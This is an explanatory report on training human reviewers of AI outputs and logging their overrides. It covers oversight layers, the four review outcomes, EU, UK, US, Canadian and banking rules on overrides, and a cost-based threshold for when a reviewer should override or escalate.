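# Training Human Reviewers of AI Outputs and Keeping Records of Their Overrides

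## What is review of AI outputs, and what counts as an override?

Banks, hospitals, government offices and AI companies use AI systems to score, recommend, draft and decide, and many of them assign people to check the results. Those people can accept an output, change it or reject it. Researchers and regulators usually call this practice human oversight. How well reviewers do it depends on what their employer taught them, when it told them to step in, and how much time and authority it gave them. Anyone who later wants to assess their work has to rely mostly on records made at the time.

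Suppose an AI system at a benefits office reads 10,000 claims each month and recommends granting or refusing each one. The numbers are invented, but the arrangement is ordinary. Of these recommendations, 400 are wrong, either refusing people who qualify or paying people who don't, and nobody in the office knows which ones. A reviewer looks at every recommendation alongside the claimant's file before it takes effect.

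*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, offers a working definition of what this reviewer is doing. It describes human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job to an acceptable level. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. A colleague who happens to notice a strange refusal on the printer is not doing this deliberately, because nobody gave him the job or trained him for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a reviewer who opens all 10,000 files but corrects none of the 400 errors has not overseen the system effectively.

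### What a reviewer can do

A reviewer is someone an organisation assigns to check an AI system's outputs, with the authority to change or stop them. A clerk who can only forward the system's recommendations is not a reviewer. The system's user usually isn't one either. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mental-health chatbot, where the patient is the user and someone else watches the conversation for signs of danger, such as talk of suicide. But one person can have both roles, such as a radiologist who reads a scan with an AI tool's help and overrules the tool when it is wrong.

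An intervention is any action a reviewer takes against an output or against the system itself. An override is an intervention that replaces or rejects the AI's output in a particular case. If the system recommends refusing a claim and the reviewer grants it, she has overridden the system. If she corrects a misspelt street name in the letter and lets the refusal stand, she has intervened without overriding. Overrides are easy to identify when the decision is to grant or refuse, but much harder when the AI writes a whole radiology report and the doctor rewrites two sentences of it. Unless an organisation settles how much editing counts as an override, two reviewers doing the same work will record different numbers of them.

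Escalation passes a case to someone with more expertise or authority, such as a specialist in disability claims. It is not itself an override, since the specialist may agree with the AI's output. Suspension takes the system out of use, entirely or for one class of cases. Who may suspend a system varies widely. In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic control example, controllers and their supervisors can disable a malfunctioning tool immediately. In their radiology example, the radiologist can override a single reading, but only a clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected conditions.

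Reviewers need more than authority for review to work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out four requirements, which Ditz and colleagues also use in their analysis. The reviewer needs to know enough about the system, and about what her intervention will do, to recognise problems (epistemic access). She needs the means to change the result (causal power). She needs control over her own actions, which fatigue or a threat can take away (self-control), and she has to want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). A benefits reviewer with every permission the software offers may still lack self-control in this sense if she is tired at the end of the day.

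### Before, during or after

The benefits office checks each recommendation before it takes effect, so an override there only delays the claimant's decision. Many other systems act before anyone reviews their output. An automated insulin pump, another of the cases in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, adjusts the background dose on its own, often while its owner sleeps. The patient watches the glucose trend, responds to alarms, and can override a suggested dose or switch the automation off. This is live monitoring with power to stop, and it depends on warnings that come early enough for somebody to act on them.

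The office could also let all 10,000 recommendations take effect and have a senior caseworker review a few hundred files at the end of the month. She can still reopen a wrongly refused claim, but by then the claimant has gone weeks without the money, and errors outside her sample go uncorrected. Later review is mainly useful for showing patterns that nobody could see one file at a time.

People in the field often classify these arrangements by the human's role. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual labels: a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Approving each decision gives the strongest control, but it is the slowest method and becomes rubber-stamping under heavy volume.

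*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how reviewers experience that volume. In its workshops, four groups of three people had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or a little under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. With only twelve participants, all new to the task, the workshops can't show how many errors a working office would miss, but they are relevant because the benefits office has also chosen to check every file, at 10,000 a month.

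### Who makes the override and who reads about it

The reviewer at her desk is only one part of the arrangement that Gaube and colleagues describe. They divide oversight into at least three layers:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs. People in this layer halt, modify or override an output before it does harm.
- Systemic oversight deals with many cases together. People here recalibrate, retrain or redesign the system, or change the task, the staffing or the organisation around it.
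- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations, for instance by ordering the developers to retrain a model.

In the benefits office, the reviewer works in the real-time layer, the analysts who maintain the system work in the systemic layer, and a compliance officer works in the third. The reviewer makes the overrides on individual claims. Her decisions go into an override log, a structured record of reviewers' agreements and overrides, with their reasons and context. The people in the other two layers are its main readers. In the air traffic control example, developers and data scientists analyse logged data on accepted and rejected recommendations to find failures and retrain the models. In the radiology example, senior clinicians and safety teams meet weekly or monthly to look for clusters of overrides, among other things. Compliance staff in air traffic control work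 from aggregated logs and incident reports, and can demand further evidence or suspend the system.

A hiring case from the same framework, the closest of its cases to the benefits office, shows why the layers are separated. An AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially when the applicant's first language is not English, so some good applicants receive low scores. A hiring manager reviewing one applicant sees the low score and may notice that the recording is poor. She can set the score aside and judge the applicant herself. A technician who compares scores across groups of applicants can see that the problem affects many of them and can stop the scoring module.

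The technician's information depends on what the manager passes on. In the hiring example, staff document their work by reporting issues to the other layers, while in air traffic control the systems log every action controllers take. Logging every action is far more useful for judging an AI system, because problem reports alone don't show the technician whether managers examined the remaining scores and agreed with them or never looked at them.

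Gaube and colleagues filled in all of these cases as exercises to try out a documentation template. They did not measure whether an organisation with three layers suffers less harm than one with a single reviewer. The exercises did reveal some design faults. For example, writing out the roles in the hiring case exposed a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other.

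### The four outcomes of a review

An override records what the reviewer did but does not establish that she was right. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Here the signal is an error by the AI, and the reviewer gathers clues until she has enough to act or decides that there is nothing to act on. The recommendation is either correct or wrong, and she either accepts or overrides it, so there are four possible outcomes.

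| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is wrong (400 a month)** | Error caught | Missed error |
| **Recommendation is correct (9,600 a month)** | Mistaken override | Correct acceptance |

When a reviewer in the benefits office misses an error, the wrong decision stands with a human signature under it. A mistaken override is worse in one respect, because the decision was right until the reviewer changed it. Efforts to reduce one of these failures can easily increase the other. For example, a reviewer whose manager scolds her for missed errors may begin to overturn anything that looks odd. Gaube and colleagues allow for this by treating error-catching as only one way oversight can be effective. Under a more demanding standard, which they call synergy, the reviewer must correct wrong outputs and leave good ones alone, so that human and machine together do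 better than either would separately.

The table simplifies what happens in practice. An escalated case can't be placed in it until the specialist decides. If the system recommends an amount of money and not just a yes or a no, a reviewer can replace one wrong figure with another, and "error caught" then overstates what she did. Somebody also has to know the right answer before placing any case in a row. The reviewer does not know it when she decides, and the office may learn it only months later, from an appeal or an audit, or never.

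Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available contrary evidence, is one cause of missed errors. For example, a reviewer shows automation bias when she confirms the refusal of a claim even though the payslips in front of her put the claimant's income below the limit.

### Why keep reviewers, and Green's objection

Faas and colleagues list practical, ethical and legal reasons why organisations still have a person review AI outputs. Reviewers can take over when a system fails and can detect inaccurate or discriminatory outputs. They preserve human judgement in decisions that affect someone's life, which matters most when a claim fits no category, such as one from a woman who separated from her husband halfway through the month but still shares his address. Having a reviewer also makes somebody accountable for the result. The law may also require human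 oversight in high-risk uses, as the European Union's AI Act does.

As Sterz and colleagues point out, it is odd that organisations often buy an AI system because they expect it to decide better than their experts, and then appoint those same experts to catch its mistakes.

Ben Green argues that human oversight can do damage as well as be a weak safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do the checking that the policies ask of them. Second, because the policies assume that people can, they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or contested algorithms, and they let vendors and agencies escape responsibility for the harm. Suppose the benefits system misreads seasonal income and keeps refusing farm workers who qualify. The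 office ought to repair the system or stop using it, but with a reviewer in place, it can instead say that a person checked every refusal. The blame then falls on the reviewer, who had a few minutes for each file and no say in buying the system.

The strength of this objection depends on how badly reviewers perform. If the reviewer caught nearly all of the 400 errors, the reassurance she provides would be largely deserved. The general evidence does not show how well reviewers in any particular office perform. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators did identify a system's errors, but also note that training and showing confidence scores have had inconsistent benefits. Part of Green's argument would hold even if review were excellent, because overriding wrong refusals one at a time does not make a system fit for a purpose it should never have been used for.

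Defenders of oversight can reply, but their reply concedes that an organisation must show that its reviewers reduce harm before it relies on them. Green would similarly require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, provide empirical evidence for any human oversight it proposes, and then submit both to democratic public review before adoption. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) applies this demand to systems already in use. It argues that a declaration of oversight proves nothing, and that an inspector should look at how often reviewers reject or correct outputs, their reasons, the time they spend and the training they received. The inspector should also read individual cases, because a high correction rate may come from mistaken overrides rather than good oversight.

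In its checklist on human intervention in automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) would match the effort to the risk, with more formal and robust oversight where a decision threatens people's rights. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two options for testing compliance: checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical testing, which takes far more resources. The benefits office can confirm in an afternoon that a reviewer opened all 10,000 files, but to learn how many of the 400 errors she caught, it has to pay someone to work out the right answers independently.

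## What do laws, regulators and standards ask for?

Few legal texts require an organisation to write down why a reviewer overrode an AI system. The European Union's AI Act requires trained reviewers and automatic logs of the system's operation, but not a record of the reviewer's reasons. The most detailed rules on overrides are older than the AI Act and apply to banks that rate borrowers. There are also many voluntary guidelines, and some are more specific than the laws they explain.

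### The AI Act's duties and their new dates

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If the benefits office is in the EU, the software company that sold it the system is the provider and the office is the deployer. Most of the duties on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing who qualifies for public benefits or screening job applicants, and AI in certain products regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

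The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Commission had wanted the start to depend on when the standards were ready, but the final text has fixed dates.

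If a high-risk system went into service before the Act's start date for such systems, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. So if the benefits office switches its system on in October 2027 and doesn't change the design, it has almost three years before it must meet the high-risk duties. A private employer with a CV-screening tool of the same age, also unchanged, has no final deadline.

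Article 14, on human oversight, is mainly addressed to the provider. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to do so must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
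- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

These requirements apply to the product, and the Act qualifies them with "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider has to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, but the article doesn't include a test of whether they resist it. A provider could argue that a warning on the first screen and a chapter in the manual are enough. An authority that wanted more could point to the word "effectively" in the article's first paragraph, and would then have to choose between the checklists and empirical tests that Langer and colleagues described.

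Article 14 is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, but are otherwise free to organise the work as they like. The article sets no curriculum, number of training hours or examination. The support requirement could matter in practice. A benefits office that trains its reviewers well but gives them 10,000 files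 a month has arguably not supported them, although the article gives no figure for a reasonable caseload.

Neither article lists conditions under which a reviewer must override a particular output. Their clearest criterion for intervening is for suspending the system. If a deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. This partly answers Green's complaint that human oversight lets agencies keep faulty algorithms running. Once the benefits office has reason to think that its system keeps refusing farm workers who qualify, it can't leave the system running and just correct their claims one at a time. But somebody has to notice the pattern first, and that depends on what the office has recorded.

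### What became of the AI literacy duty

Article 4 covers all AI systems, including those that are not high-risk, and has applied since 2 February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Omnibus weakened this requirement. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what their staff already know and where they will use the system, but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. According to the legislators, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones most.

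Ensuring AI literacy remains a legal duty. A&O Shearman classify it as an obligation of means, so an organisation must make an effort but need not achieve a particular result. According to the *AI literacy* page of the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the duty does not require a standard course, a certificate or an AI officer, and the authorities do not routinely check training in advance. The regulator still recommends recording what each measure covered, how long it lasted and who took part, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if somebody is harmed.

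The Omnibus did not soften Article 26 as it did Article 4. Reviewers of high-risk systems will still have to have the necessary competence and training, and an employer can't meet that requirement just by showing that it offered a webinar. Until December 2027, though, the benefits office is subject only to the Act's weaker training duty, in Article 4.

### Event logs and override logs

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, or helping the deployer monitor its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides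 otherwise. The Omnibus did not change this wording.

A log of this kind is not an override log, because it does not capture the reviewer's reasons by itself. Suppose the benefits system processes a claim at 10:42 and recommends refusal, then a reviewer opens the file at 10:43 and grants the claim at 10:46. An event log could contain all of these times and both results. But it would not show that she had compared two payslips and found that the system had counted one month's wages twice, unless she had a field to type this in or a reason code to select.

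The event log might not contain her decision. Many offices run the AI tool in one program and decide cases in another. The Act requires only the logs that the AI system generates, so the tool's log can end with the recommendation to refuse. An analyst could then find overrides only by matching the two sets of records, if both still exist. An appeal can take longer than six months, and an office that keeps its logs only for that minimum period may have deleted the system's recommendation by then.

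There is a reasonable argument that the Act requires logs to show when a reviewer overrides an output, though its wording doesn't suggest this. Deployers have to monitor the system, the log must include events relevant to that monitoring, and a reviewer's rejection of an output is highly relevant. The argument is much weaker for logging the reviewer's reasons, since Article 12 is about what the system records automatically, and the provider decides which events those are at the design stage. The Act requires the log to identify the people who verified the results in only one case, remote biometric identification.

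### Draft standards and the Spanish guideline

The Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Once the EU publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, an organisation that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. An organisation may comply in another way, but then it has to show that it meets the requirements.

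The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a series of standards, numbered 18229, for logging and oversight. Part 1 was once meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, but the May 2026 draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), covers only logging. The draft is at the enquiry stage, when national members comment and vote. According to its cover, it is not yet a European Standard and may change without notice. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that a related international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft but was also unfinished.

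The draft's table of contents closely follows the purposes in Article 12, with separate headings for events that indicate risk, events that suggest a substantial modification, events for monitoring after sale and events that help the deployer. It also has a heading on continually reassessing which events to log. "Natural persons involved in review" have a heading only under remote biometric identification, as in the Act. The standard probably won't contain a complete design for an override log.

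Human oversight now has its own draft, Part 3. DIN, the German standards institute, published it for comment on 7 August 2026, and its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) page lists 7 October 2026 as the end of the public enquiry. According to DIN, Part 3, like Part 1, is written primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so the managers of reviewers are not its main readers. The final version could come fairly quickly. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the standards bodies decided that a draft with a positive enquiry vote could be published without a second, formal vote.

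In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency has published a practical guideline on human oversight (AESIA, 2025). It is not legally binding, and the agency wrote it before the Omnibus and plans to update it. But it is more concrete than the Act in several places, and one of its two running examples, a system that proposes amounts of public aid for families, is very close to the benefits office example.

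The agency makes several recommendations on training that are not in Article 26. It recommends a training plan for everyone who works with the system, covering the design measures behind the system, the screens people use to monitor it, and the arrangements for governance and risk. An evaluation should follow to confirm that people have learned the material. In its medical example, the agency calls for particular attention to training whenever a new version of the data or the model arrives.

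The guideline also proposes a forced error mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so the organisation can see whether people catch them. In the aid example, the system proposes an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to mark it as wrong and enter the right range. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a false output in live use could cause a real error. A deployer can use it before launch and later as a training exercise.

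For high-risk uses, the agency usually recommends that a person validate every action, even when the volume is high. It is wary of letting the system act first and correcting it afterwards, because the harm to people's rights may be hard to reverse. This advice is hard to reconcile with what Faas and colleagues' workshops suggested about checking everything at speed. The guideline also does not cover what an office should do if it has too few reviewers.

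AESIA recommends storing, for each case, both the action the system proposed and the action the responsible person finally carried out. If the system proposed €300 for a family and the official paid €450, comparing the two amounts shows the override even if nobody labelled it as one. These records would not include the official's reason, but they would solve the problem of logs that end with the system's recommendation.

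### The United Kingdom

UK data protection law restricts significant decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended that law to define a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Organisations therefore have a strong interest in calling their reviewers' involvement meaningful, and the regulator needs a way to tell whether it is.

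The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces this law, has published a toolkit with a page on *Human review*. The ICO expects organisations to log when reviewers override AI decisions, "including the reasons why". It also expects them to record human review decisions generally, along with what reviewers considered in making them. An organisation that does both will have a nearly complete override log.

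Under the toolkit, reviewers should also have appropriate qualifications, adequate training, a manageable caseload and enough time. They should be independent and able to influence senior decisions, and their job descriptions should reflect reporting lines that allow this. A benefits reviewer who can grant any claim, but whose complaints about the system go no further than her team leader, would not meet this standard. If the organisation outsources review, it should check that the contractor carries out the reviews at the right stages and as directed.

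The ICO says less about when a reviewer should intervene. It expects a documented test plan with a sampling method, a target accuracy rate and an acceptable tolerance for errors, and it suggests moving to manual review when automated decisions fall outside that tolerance. It lists checklists, standard review procedures and deliberately misleading test cases as "options to consider", which carry less weight than its expectations. The toolkit also calls for a way to review reviewers' decisions again, because they may introduce errors.

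None of this is law in its own right, so an organisation does not break the law merely by lacking an override log. But the ICO warns that ineffective human review may breach several articles of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection statute. An organisation under investigation would also find it hard to show that its reviewers had exercised judgement if it had kept no record of it.

### Banks in the European Union

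Banks have been recording overrides for much longer, because regulators let some of them use their own models to work out how much capital they must hold. The model estimates each borrower's chance of default and assigns a grade. A credit officer who knows that a company has just lost its largest customer can give the company a worse grade. This is an override in the ordinary sense, whether the model is a simple regression or a machine-learning system.

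Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, binding since 2014, covers more of the subject than anything in the AI Act. A bank must document the situations in which human judgement may override the inputs or outputs of the rating process, and who may approve this. It must record each override and the person responsible. It must then analyse how the overridden loans performed, including those overridden by each responsible person.

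The European Banking Authority's 2017 guidelines on estimating default risk and losses, which have applied since 2021, add detail. A bank should record the size of each override, the reason for it, the date, and who made and approved it. Where possible, the officer should choose the justification from a predefined list, which makes these guidelines one of the few official texts to recommend reason codes. The bank should also set a maximum acceptable override rate for each model and act when overrides exceed it.

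The guidelines let a bank lower a borrower's grade as far as it likes, but require it to limit how far an override can improve on the model's estimate. This is because a better grade generally means that the bank has to hold less capital, which gives it a financial motive to override upwards. The benefits office could also treat the two directions differently, though it is less clear which one to limit, since a wrongly refused claim and a wrongly paid one harm different people.

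Suppose a bank is analysing one officer's overrides and finds that she has moved 200 companies from a grade in which 3% of borrowers default each year to one in which 1% do. If about six of the 200 default within the year, the model's grade was about right and the officer was too generous. If only two default, she knew something that was missing from the model. Luck can easily change such small counts, so the bank would want several years of them before praising or retraining anyone.

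Banks can do this because they eventually see which loans default, whereas the benefits office may never learn whether a refusal was right. If other sectors copied the banks' rules, they would have better records, but those records would not show who had been right.

Some of the AI Act's duties will also apply to banks, because Annex III lists scoring a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Under Article 26, a bank that complies with financial law on internal governance is treated as meeting the Act's general monitoring duty, and it keeps the automatic logs with the documentation it already maintains under that law.

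### Banks in the United States

American supervisors once had a passage on overrides nearly as useful as the European one, in SR 11-7, the model risk guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in April 2011. It said that users of almost any model will sometimes ignore, alter or reverse its output, and that this is a sign the model has limitations or is not working as intended. Banks were to evaluate the reasons, document the overrides and track how they turned out. If overrides were very common, or if they consistently gave better results than the model, the model often needed revision.

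In April 2026 the agencies replaced that guidance with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which has no passage on overrides, only more general advice. It recommends comparing a model's outputs with real-world results and describes user feedback as valuable. It says documentation can help a bank track "recommendations, responses, and exceptions". Where a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, it suggests testing that judgement with numbers, but this applies to the people who built the model, not to a loan officer who disagrees with its output.

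The closing lines are the closest to the old passage. They cover vendor models, for which analysis of performance may support an "overlay or adjustment to model output". A bank that customises such a model should document, justify and evaluate the adjustments. But an override changes the result for one borrower rather than the model that scores every borrower, so a bank could follow these lines carefully and still have no record of its officers' overrides.

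The guidance also has a narrower scope and less force. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving", and refers banks to their own risk management for those tools. Banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance, but the agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or unsafe practices.

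It is uncertain how much this changes in practice. Large banks built override tracking into their systems over fifteen years and have business reasons to keep it. But a bank setting up its first AI review process will do so without the American text that explained why overrides deserve analysis, which is no longer in force. The replacement excludes the systems whose reviewers have the least experience to draw on, such as those that draft a credit memo or act through an agent.

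### Canada, NIST and California

Since April 2020, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire, before they use automation in decisions about people. Departments state in it whether the system allows human override and whether they have a process to log overrides.

A department can answer no to the second question and still proceed with the project. Good answers earn mitigation points, and a department that earns at least 80% of the available points can deduct 15% from its raw impact score. The score determines which of four impact levels applies, and the directive's requirements, including those on training and human involvement, increase with the level. An override log therefore helps a department towards a lower level and perhaps lighter duties, which is a mild incentive to keep one.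 Because the question is about instances of overrides, a count without reasons would apparently be enough to answer yes.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Three of its items deal with reviewers. MAP 3.4 calls for organisations to define, assess and document processes for making sure that operators are proficient with the system, and MAP 3.5 calls for the same for human oversight. MANAGE 4.1 covers monitoring after deployment, including mechanisms for capturing user input and for "appeal and override". NIST does not specify what to record about an override. The items are useful mainly as a reminder that an organisation should be able to show a document for each.

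California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making place duties on businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans. The duties do not apply if a human is sufficiently involved, which the regulations define as knowing how to interpret and use the output, reviewing and analysing it together with other relevant information, and having the authority to make or change the decision. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these duties.

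This definition is a sensible, short description of a competent reviewer. But meeting it exempts a business from the rules altogether, which gives the business a reason to describe its reviewers generously. The definition does not require businesses to log what reviewers do. A landlord whose assistant approves each tenant score after a glance may claim that the assistant analysed it. A regulator who doubts this will want evidence such as override rates and review times, which the landlord may not have collected.

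The table compares the texts on the points that matter most to someone setting up a review process.

| Text | Who it addresses | Training | Intervention criteria | Records | Force and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Measures to support AI literacy, no guaranteed level | None | None required | Binding since February 2025, weaker wording since July 2026 |
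| AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Necessary competence and training for reviewers | Suspension if use may present a risk | Automatic event logs, at least six months | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| prEN 18229, Parts 1 and 3 | Mainly organisations that supply AI systems | Not settled | Not settled | Events to log, in Part 1 | Drafts at enquiry |
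| AESIA guideline | Providers and deployers in Spain | Training plan with evaluation, forced errors | A person validates each high-risk action | System's proposal and final action | Not binding, December 2025 |
| ICO toolkit | Organisations under UK data protection law | Adequate training, appropriate qualifications | Error tolerances, optional checklists | Overrides with reasons | Guidance |
| Capital Requirements Regulation, Article 172(3) | EU banks that use their own rating models | Not covered | Documented situations for overrides | Each override and the person responsible | Binding since 2014 |
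| European Banking Authority guidelines | The same banks | Not covered in the override passage | Written policy, limits on upward overrides, maximum rate | Size, rationale, date, people | Banks must make every effort to comply, since 2021 |
| SR 11-7 | US banks | Not covered in the override passage | None for single cases | Documented overrides, reasons and results | Guidance, 2011 to April 2026 |
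| SR 26-2 | Mainly US banks above $30 billion | No reviewer training | None | Adjustments to customised vendor models | Guidance since April 2026, not enforceable |
| Canadian directive and assessment | Federal departments | Rises with impact level | Human involvement rises with impact level | A question on logging overrides | Binding since April 2020 |
| NIST framework | Any organisation | Documented operator proficiency | Documented oversight process | Mechanism for override, no fields | Voluntary, 2023 |
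| California regulations | Businesses that make significant decisions | Reviewer must know how to use the output | None for single cases | No override log in the definition | Binding, compliance by January 2027 |

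## How are intervention criteria set?

An organisation that employs reviewers needs a routing rule and an intervention criterion, which people often confuse. The routing rule determines which of the AI system's outputs a reviewer sees. The intervention criterion is the condition under which she must or may act against one of those outputs.

The benefits office has the simplest routing rule, because all 10,000 monthly recommendations go to a reviewer. But that rule doesn't help her decide what to do about a refusal that looks slightly odd. Another office might send its reviewer only the 500 least certain claims, with precise instructions for each type. If that office later finds a wrong refusal that nobody corrected, it needs to check whether the reviewer ever saw the claim, because rewriting her instructions won't help if she didn't.

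### How sure does a reviewer have to be?

Reviewers are rarely certain that an output is wrong, so a criterion has to specify how much doubt justifies an override. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that a recommendation is wrong, L the harm from leaving a wrong recommendation in place, and K the harm from overriding a correct one. Both harms can include financial loss, hardship and delay, as long as the office measures them on the same scale.

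If she accepts the recommendation, the expected cost is p × L. If she overrides it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × K. Overriding is therefore the cheaper choice when

p × L > (1 − p) × K, or p > K / (K + L).

If L is 9 and K is 1, the threshold is 1/10, so the reviewer should override once she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the recommendation is wrong. This means she will override many recommendations that she believes are probably right. At p = 20%, for example, four out of five of her overrides are mistakes. Those four mistakes cause a total loss of 4, while the one error she catches would have caused a loss of 9.

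Even with a 10% threshold, she needs evidence that a recommendation is wrong before she overrides it. Only 400 of the 10,000 recommendations are wrong, so p is 4% before she opens the file. Raising p to 10% means moving the odds from 1:24 to 1:9, so the evidence has to be about 2.7 times as likely to appear in a wrong recommendation as in a correct one. A payslip that contradicts the system's income figure would easily be enough, while a misspelt street name probably wouldn't.

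Now suppose she can also escalate the claim to a specialist who always finds the right answer, with a loss of 0.45 for the time and delay. She then has three options, and their expected losses depend on p.

| Chance that the recommendation is wrong | Accept | Override | Escalate | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.45 | Accept |
| 8% | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.45 | Escalate |
| 30% | 2.70 | 0.70 | 0.45 | Escalate |
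| 70% | 6.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | Override |

The expected loss from escalating to the specialist is 0.45. The expected loss from accepting is 9p, which reaches 0.45 at p = 5%, and the expected loss from overriding is 1 − p, which falls to 0.45 at p = 55%. She should therefore accept below 5%, escalate from 5% to 55%, and override above 55%. At 20%, she would have overridden before, but she should now ask the specialist.

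The range for escalation shrinks as the cost of consulting the specialist rises, and disappears at a cost of 0.9. It also shrinks if the specialist makes mistakes. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) adds the expected cost of the expert's errors to the cost of consulting one. If the benefits specialist is right 95% of the time, whatever the correct answer is, the same method gives a range from about 6% to 36%. If the specialist is right only 75% of the time, escalating is never worthwhile.

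### What the threshold assumes

The derivation assumes only two possible answers. If a refusal is wrong, the right decision must be to grant, so an override always corrects the error. The assumption fails when the system proposes an amount of money, since a reviewer may know the figure is wrong without knowing the right one. She should then recalculate the amount or escalate the claim.

It also assumes that the office knows how harmful each kind of mistake is. Nobody can measure exactly how much worse it is to leave a family without money than to pay one that doesn't qualify, but a rough estimate is still useful. If K is 1, the threshold is 20% when L is 4 and 5% when L is 19. An office that can agree only that L is somewhere in that range still knows that its reviewers shouldn't wait until they are 50% sure.

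A single threshold may not suit every recommendation. Suppose the office judges wrongly refusing a claim to be nine times as bad as wrongly paying one. The reviewer should then override a recommendation to refuse if she thinks the chance that it is wrong is above 10%. Overriding a recommendation to grant risks the worse error, so she should do that only if she thinks the chance that it is wrong is above 90%.

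The last assumption is that p is calibrated. A reviewer is calibrated if about one in ten of the claims she gives a 10% chance of error turn out to be wrong. If three in ten of the claims she puts at 5% are wrong, she will accept many that she should override, even if she follows the threshold exactly. The office can check her calibration by having her write down estimates for a few hundred claims with known answers.

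### Sensitivity and readiness to intervene

A threshold governs how readily a reviewer intervenes, but it can't make her better at recognising errors. Langer and colleagues' signal detection account of oversight distinguishes sensitivity from response bias. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Response bias is how inclined she is to report an error, given the evidence she perceives. Psychologists describe this bias with a criterion, the amount of evidence a person needs before she acts.

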